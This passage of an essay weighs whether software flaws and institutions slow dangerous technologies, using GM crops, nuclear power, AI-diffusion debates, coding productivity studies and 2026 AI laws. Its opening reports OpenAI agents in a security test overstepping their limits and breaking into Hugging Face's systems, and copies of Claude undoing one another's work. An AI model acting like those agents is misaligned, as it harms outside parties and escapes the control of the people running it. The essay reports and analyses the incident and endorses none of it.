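Lanier had joked that a Windows crash would stop the robots, which would then beg people to reboot them. Sumner had a somewhat similar experience when the machine on which the copies of Claude were working ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The work resumed each time because Sumner wanted the job finished. Since people build machines to use them, they have a reason to restart them, and a crash protects people from a machine only if nobody wants it running again.

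More serious evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The agents were reliable enough to get in but not reliable in judging whether they should, so their unreliability protected no one. This fits the earlier suggestion that software of middling quality might be the most dangerous kind, since less capable agents would have failed to get in and agents with better judgment would probably have stopped.

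The break-in also falls well short of what Joy feared. The agents did not turn into a species, and outsiders could later investigate what they had done. But Joy's argument did not depend on the machines being malicious, and it is uncomfortable that a test meant to measure the agents harmed an outside company.

Lanier could fairly say that the break-in supports his point about responsibility. People designed the test and decided to run it with capable agents, and saying that "the AI escaped" would let them off too easily. Sumner's smaller troubles also support it. The copies of Claude undid one another's work until he ruled out the commands responsible, and the job stalled at times because he had forgotten to change a setting on the machine. Yet Lanier's phrase for machine autonomy, "the abdication of human responsibility", suggests that somebody chose to give up control. Sumner had not. He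 watched the copies for most of the 11 days, and they still did things he had not foreseen. He was responsible for those mistakes but did not control them until he noticed them. Holding people to account gives them a reason to be more careful next time, which is valuable, but it works only after the event, and Joy was worried about mistakes that would leave no chance to do better.

### Lanier after the manifesto

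In Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006), Lanier sketched a future in which robots do most of the work, survival costs almost nothing, and the people who own the networks grow so rich that they become a separate species. He set part of it in Cambodia in 2025, where a person living on a dollar a day could have a robot remove a cancer for a quarter. He called this a farce, because brittle software would have "a huge dampening effect" on any such takeoff. But he wrote that his forecast would change if someone found a way to get rid of brittleness, and the scenario would then become possible or even normal.

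This is a better forecast than the one in the manifesto because Lanier states what everything depends on. He also warned readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to have solved the problem, since work on it kept producing promising partial results that came to nothing. That was sound advice in 2006, though anyone who followed it would have dismissed neural networks for several years too long.

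In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier's interest had moved from whether software works to what it does to the people who use it. One example, which the Los Angeles Times cited in its review, is MIDI, a scheme for describing the notes of a keyboard synthesizer. One of his colleagues had designed it casually. It became the standard way to represent music in software because it was available and other programmers could build on it, and it changed how music sounds. Lanier worried that people were becoming like MIDI notes, limited to what a computer can represent. His complaint about lock-in no longer depended on software failing, since any harm MIDI did came from software that worked.

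By April 2023, when *The New Yorker* published Lanier's essay "There Is No A.I.", millions of people were using ChatGPT. Lanier did not deny that the new programs were impressive or predict that they would crash. He welcomed them as a possible cure for brittleness, since a more flexible computer might adapt to people who had spent decades adapting to computers. But he denied that they were creatures, and preferred to think of a language model as a form of collaboration among all the people whose writing went into it. He wanted companies to trace each answer back to the people who had contributed most and to credit or pay them, a proposal he called "data dignity".

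The description suits language models better than it suits all learned software. The first AlphaGo learned from human games, and one could imagine paying the players, but AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. As agents learn more by trial and error, it becomes harder to identify human collaborators. Tracing an answer to its sources might also help people judge how far to trust it, but it would not have stopped any agent from going outside its test.

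In the essay, Lanier made a large concession to Joy. He wrote that people could still design and operate the technology badly enough to cause their own extinction, and that treating it as a mythical being made this more likely. In 2000 he had argued that bad software would protect humanity, but by 2023 he saw badly designed software as a possible cause of its extinction. He did not present this as a change of mind, and in one respect it wasn't, because he had always blamed people. But he no longer had an engineering argument for expecting safety.

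His 2025 essay for the same magazine, "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", is about people who fall in love with chatbots. It returns to his worry in the manifesto that people were changing themselves to suit their software. People had more reason to change for the chatbots of 2025 than for a credit-rating program, because they enjoyed talking to the chatbots much more.

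## 2001 to 2026: Whether institutions slowed these technologies

If bad software no longer offers protection, the remaining argument is Brown and Duguid's about society. Two of their examples, modified crops and nuclear power, now provide another 25 years of history to test it against. Institutions can stop a technology, delay it or push it elsewhere, and these outcomes are not equally reassuring. A delay helps only if people use the time. Pushing a technology into another country does little for safety if the harm can spread from there.

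### Modified crops

Food biotechnology grew after Henry Miller declared it dead. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2000, according to ISAAA, which promotes the technology. In 2024 they planted about 210 million, according to the consultancy AgbioInvestor. More than 90 percent of the corn, soybeans and cotton grown in the United States is now genetically modified.

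In Europe, by contrast, regulators and campaigners stopped most farmers from growing modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones for about six years from 1998, and in 2015 it let member countries ban the growing of crops it had approved. Within months, 17 of the 28 had done so. Only Spain and Portugal still grow a modified crop on any scale, an insect-resistant corn that covers well under 100,000 hectares. But Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mainly to feed animals. Most of it comes from modified plants in the Americas, so the opposition mostly changed where modified crops are grown.

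Self-replication, the property that worried Joy, helped to defeat a ban on modified soybeans in Brazil, although people there planted the seed on purpose. A court blocked planting in 1998, while neighboring Argentina allowed it. Farmers in southern Brazil smuggled in Argentine seed, kept part of each harvest and planted it the next year. By 2003 so much of the southern crop was illegal that the government let farmers sell it. Brazil now grows more modified crops than any country except the United States.

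Institutions also did not slow crops according to how dangerous they were. In 2000 scientists announced Golden Rice, which makes a substance the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of that vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children every year. The Philippines did not let farmers grow the rice commercially until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Soybeans that tolerate weedkiller spread much faster, because farmers made money from them and could easily sell them as animal feed.

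Joy feared an engineered plague, and bird flu research came closer to that than crops did. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a deadly bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, and both published their results in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new experiments that might make flu and two related threats more dangerous, and in December 2017 it resumed funding with an extra review. These pauses were relinquishment on a small scale, and they amounted to a delay.

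### Nuclear power

The United States had 94 working reactors at the start of 2026, ten fewer than in 2000. Utilities had closed 13 and opened three. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost about $35 billion, up from a first estimate of $14 billion. Because of upgrades and shorter shutdowns, the remaining reactors produce slightly more electricity than the whole fleet did in 2000.

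American institutions stopped nuclear power from growing but did not eliminate it, while Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. China went from three reactors in 2000 to nearly 60. The International Energy Agency reported in January 2025 that 48 of the 52 reactors on which construction had started worldwide since 2017 were Chinese or Russian designs. Opponents who feared that an accident could spread radioactivity across borders had therefore won only part of what they wanted.

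The constraints on American nuclear power are now easing, for a reason that supports the earlier suspicion that money had slowed it more than protest had. Demand for electricity barely grew for about 15 years after 2007. Then data centers, many of them for AI, began to need much more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner had shut in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. The reactor is next to the one that partly melted down in 1979, so if public fear had been the main obstacle, it would have been one of the last to reopen.

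The government has also changed direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level. Official hopes for nuclear power have often gone unmet, and many of the new plans are restarts of old plants or promises for the 2030s. Still, the order pushes a regulator to move faster, and Brown and Duguid had counted regulators among the institutions that slow technology.

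### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument about AI much like Brown and Duguid's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explicitly reject technological determinism. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

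They expect this to take so long because an invention has to pass through several stages before it changes much. They use "invention" to mean a new AI method, such as the large language model, and "innovation" to mean building products that use the method. People and companies then have to adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes in how companies work and in laws and customs. These later stages take time even if laboratories speed up invention.

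Electricity is their main precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came once they had rearranged whole factories around the flow of production, changed how they hired and trained people, and given workers more freedom. They had to learn all of this by experiment.

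Caution slows diffusion further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a program to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to move slowly. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades because nobody could let them learn by crashing, whereas AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

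Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations run partly on unwritten knowledge, a point the anthropologists at Xerox would have recognized. An AI model cannot learn this knowledge by reading, so companies would have to collect it one industry, or sometimes one firm, at a time.

These are good reasons to expect delay in hospitals, courts and factories, but weaker reasons to expect safety, because the examples come from the institutions with the most to lose from a mistake.

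### The boldest users

In April 2025, the month the Princeton essay appeared, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It began with diffusion, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace.

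Hospitals may still lack a good program for detecting sepsis, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The figure counts doctors who asked once along with those who ask all day, but it shows that a technology can spread through a cautious profession without its institutions holding meetings, signing contracts or training staff. The AI Futures Project also cited Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

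The best part of the reply is about who has to adopt AI for it to matter. The AI Futures Project named AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies don't face most of the usual obstacles to adoption. Their staff are experts, need no regulator's permission to use a new model in their own research, and have a strong incentive to try it as soon as it works. If AI speeds up AI research, the acceleration can therefore start while hospitals are still negotiating software contracts. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence that something like this has begun.

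Narayanan and Kapoor had already offered an answer in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Faster research would then matter less than people think, because society could still control what it did with the results. The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because the harm came from a test, which is normally part of development. One could reply that connecting capable agents to a network they can escape from is a kind of deployment, whatever the company calls it. But then society's chance to control deployment comes long before a hospital decides to buy software, and very few people have a say in it.

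Another objection comes from *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies, because the early years of gradual and accelerating change can look much the same.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both groups signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. They agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology, with people moving to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly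 about whether it can come that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, so it could not be developed in a laboratory alone.

They also agreed on a good deal of policy. They thought people should not give AI control of critical systems, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably follow human intentions. They also thought developers should publish their safety measures and let independent auditors in, and that a rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment suggest that this last worry was plausible.

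Some of the shared forecasts quickly became outdated. Both sides expected that AI would still not be discovering new science on its own in early 2029, but in 2026 it was already solving famous open problems in mathematics. The *AI 2027* team's middle estimates for strong AGI had been 2030, 2033 and 2035. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that everyone who wrote its latest update expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

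Narayanan has not changed his position nearly as much. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that AI companies might well get AI to build its own successors, but that this would not put everyone out of work. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also presented measurements showing that, over roughly two years, the accuracy of AI agents had risen sharply, but their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

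He added that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. This qualification is honest, but the debate is about that very possibility. Lanier had made a similar exception for unforeseen advances in software, which have since occurred.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research group to study what slows AI's effects on society. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accused many AI executives of technological determinism and added that some of the industry's fiercest critics shared that outlook. Brown and Duguid had made the same charge against Kurzweil and Joy. It fitted Joy poorly, and it fits critics who want to slow AI down no better.

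Kapoor and colleagues also improved on Brown and Duguid by criticizing people who treat existing institutions as fixed and use them only to keep technology out. Their example was resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also asked whether clinical trials could be faster if they delay new medicines. A bottleneck can protect people from harm or only delay something useful, and it can be hard to tell which without looking closely.

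### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to measure diffusion, because programmers took up AI early and leave records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who had started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that finish a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 percent.

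Software output grew much less than the amount of coding. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the extra coding led to 50 percent more projects but only 30 percent more releases, which are versions that developers consider ready for people to use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total app use.

Some arithmetic shows how a large gain can shrink this much. In his Seoul talk, Narayanan guessed that writing and debugging code had only ever been about a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest going on deciding what to build and on testing, delivering and maintaining it. Suppose coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180 percent rise would mean, and nothing else changes. A job that used to take one day now takes

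2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 = 0.786

of a day, so output rises by about 27 percent. That is close to the 30 percent that Demirer and colleagues measured, though a count of code changes is only a rough guide to speed. Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only half.

Companies spend much of the remaining time checking work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes. Coding had become more productive, but part of the gain was lost while code waited for review.

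This is the kind of everyday resistance that Brown and Duguid said forecasters overlook. But the limit of one half holds only as long as people do the other two-thirds of the work at the old speed. In the rewrite of Bun, copies of Claude also did much of the reviewing. A company in a hurry can also review less, which would remove both the bottleneck and the protection.

The economy as a whole shows a similar gap. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is about the average growth rate since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so this figure alone gives no sign that a remarkable new technology had arrived.

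User counts give a different impression. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023. By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion across its products, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 against reading too much into such counts. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official needs to ask a chatbot only once how to set tariffs.

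Productivity figures cannot settle this dispute yet. Both sides had agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, so both should have expected ordinary growth in 2026. The figures are evidence against the view that clever models would transform the economy as soon as they appeared. They provide little evidence about a danger like Joy's, which would require only a few people, not a whole economy, to use a technology.

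### The brakes of 2026

American states have passed the first laws aimed at the most advanced AI. The news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster have summarized the main ones.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
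| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Joy had asked for inspections and for scientists willing to blow the whistle, and these laws provide some of that, but they mostly require companies to disclose information. None of them requires a company to get a license before it trains a model, as American companies had to do after 1954 before building a reactor. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them would lose less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The laws could still slow AI indirectly if a report revealed something alarming enough for legislators to act on, much as a laboratory test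 of taco shells led to the StarLink recall.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Capital B, a news site, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which had little to do with whether AI might escape human control.

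Large data centers are as easy to find and obstruct as reactors were, which Joy did not expect of the technologies he warned about. This gives local governments leverage over the largest AI companies, at least while the best models need so much hardware. The record of modified crops suggests that the companies will respond by building where they are welcome. A town that rejects a data center protects its own water supply, but models trained elsewhere will still reach it over the internet.

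The restraint closest to relinquishment was voluntary. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it had better filters against misuse.

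The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days in the middle estimate. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so it can make up some of the lost time, and because its competitors have not stopped. The estimate comes from forecasters who expect very fast progress, and nobody can check it against what would have happened otherwise. But even if the true figure is five times higher, the world would gain only 10 to 15 days.

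The delay may do more good as an example than through its direct effect. If every leading company had stopped for six weeks, the overall delay should have been much closer to six weeks. But the precedent Joy cited, on biological weapons, was a government's decision, and Amodei could commit only his own company.

### Money and the race

Raj Reddy was the critic who relied most directly on society to stop the machines. He did not believe society would spend billions on robots that exceed human abilities. Scientific American reported that he made this prediction at a Carnegie Mellon conference in October 2000, where he also made bold forecasts. He expected people to record every word and movement of their lives for less than the price of a pizza, and their great-great-grandchildren to hold conversations with the recordings.

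Reddy was badly wrong about funding. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to the Bank of England, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, roughly the cost of the whole Apollo program after inflation. Not all of this is for AI, but the Bank said that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. Although Reddy was talking about robots and most of the money has gone into chips and buildings, several of the companies spending it say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses people, and investors have lent to them anyway.

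His mistake is instructive because he did what Brown and Duguid recommended, which was to look past the technology and ask what society would do with it. He assumed that society would hold back, but it funded the technology. He may also have pictured society making a single decision, like a legislature voting on a budget, but nobody ever voted on whether to spend hundreds of billions on machines that could outdo people. Chatbots and cloud services brought in revenue, each success made it easier to raise more money, and lenders only had to judge whether they would be repaid.

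Governments have also pushed AI forward. The American, British and other governments have set up institutes to test AI for danger, but they also want their own countries to have the best AI. The AI Futures Project noted that in 2025 the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes him as saying at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." By Sinha's account, worry about AI safety was dominating public discussion that month, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

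Markets, governments and the law can speed up a technology as well as slow it down, though Brown and Duguid wrote about institutions mainly as brakes. The American government promoted nuclear power, then restrained it, and now promotes it again, partly to supply AI with electricity. Predicting how institutions will affect a technology requires knowing who gains from it and who can block it, and this can change within a few years.

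The markets that are funding AI could still stop. The Bank of England described AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. If profits disappoint, companies may cancel data centers as suddenly as American utilities canceled reactors after 1974. That could slow AI by far more than six weeks. But lenders would be reacting to losses rather than danger, so they might stop funding AI that was harmless but unprofitable, and keep funding it if it was dangerous but sold well.
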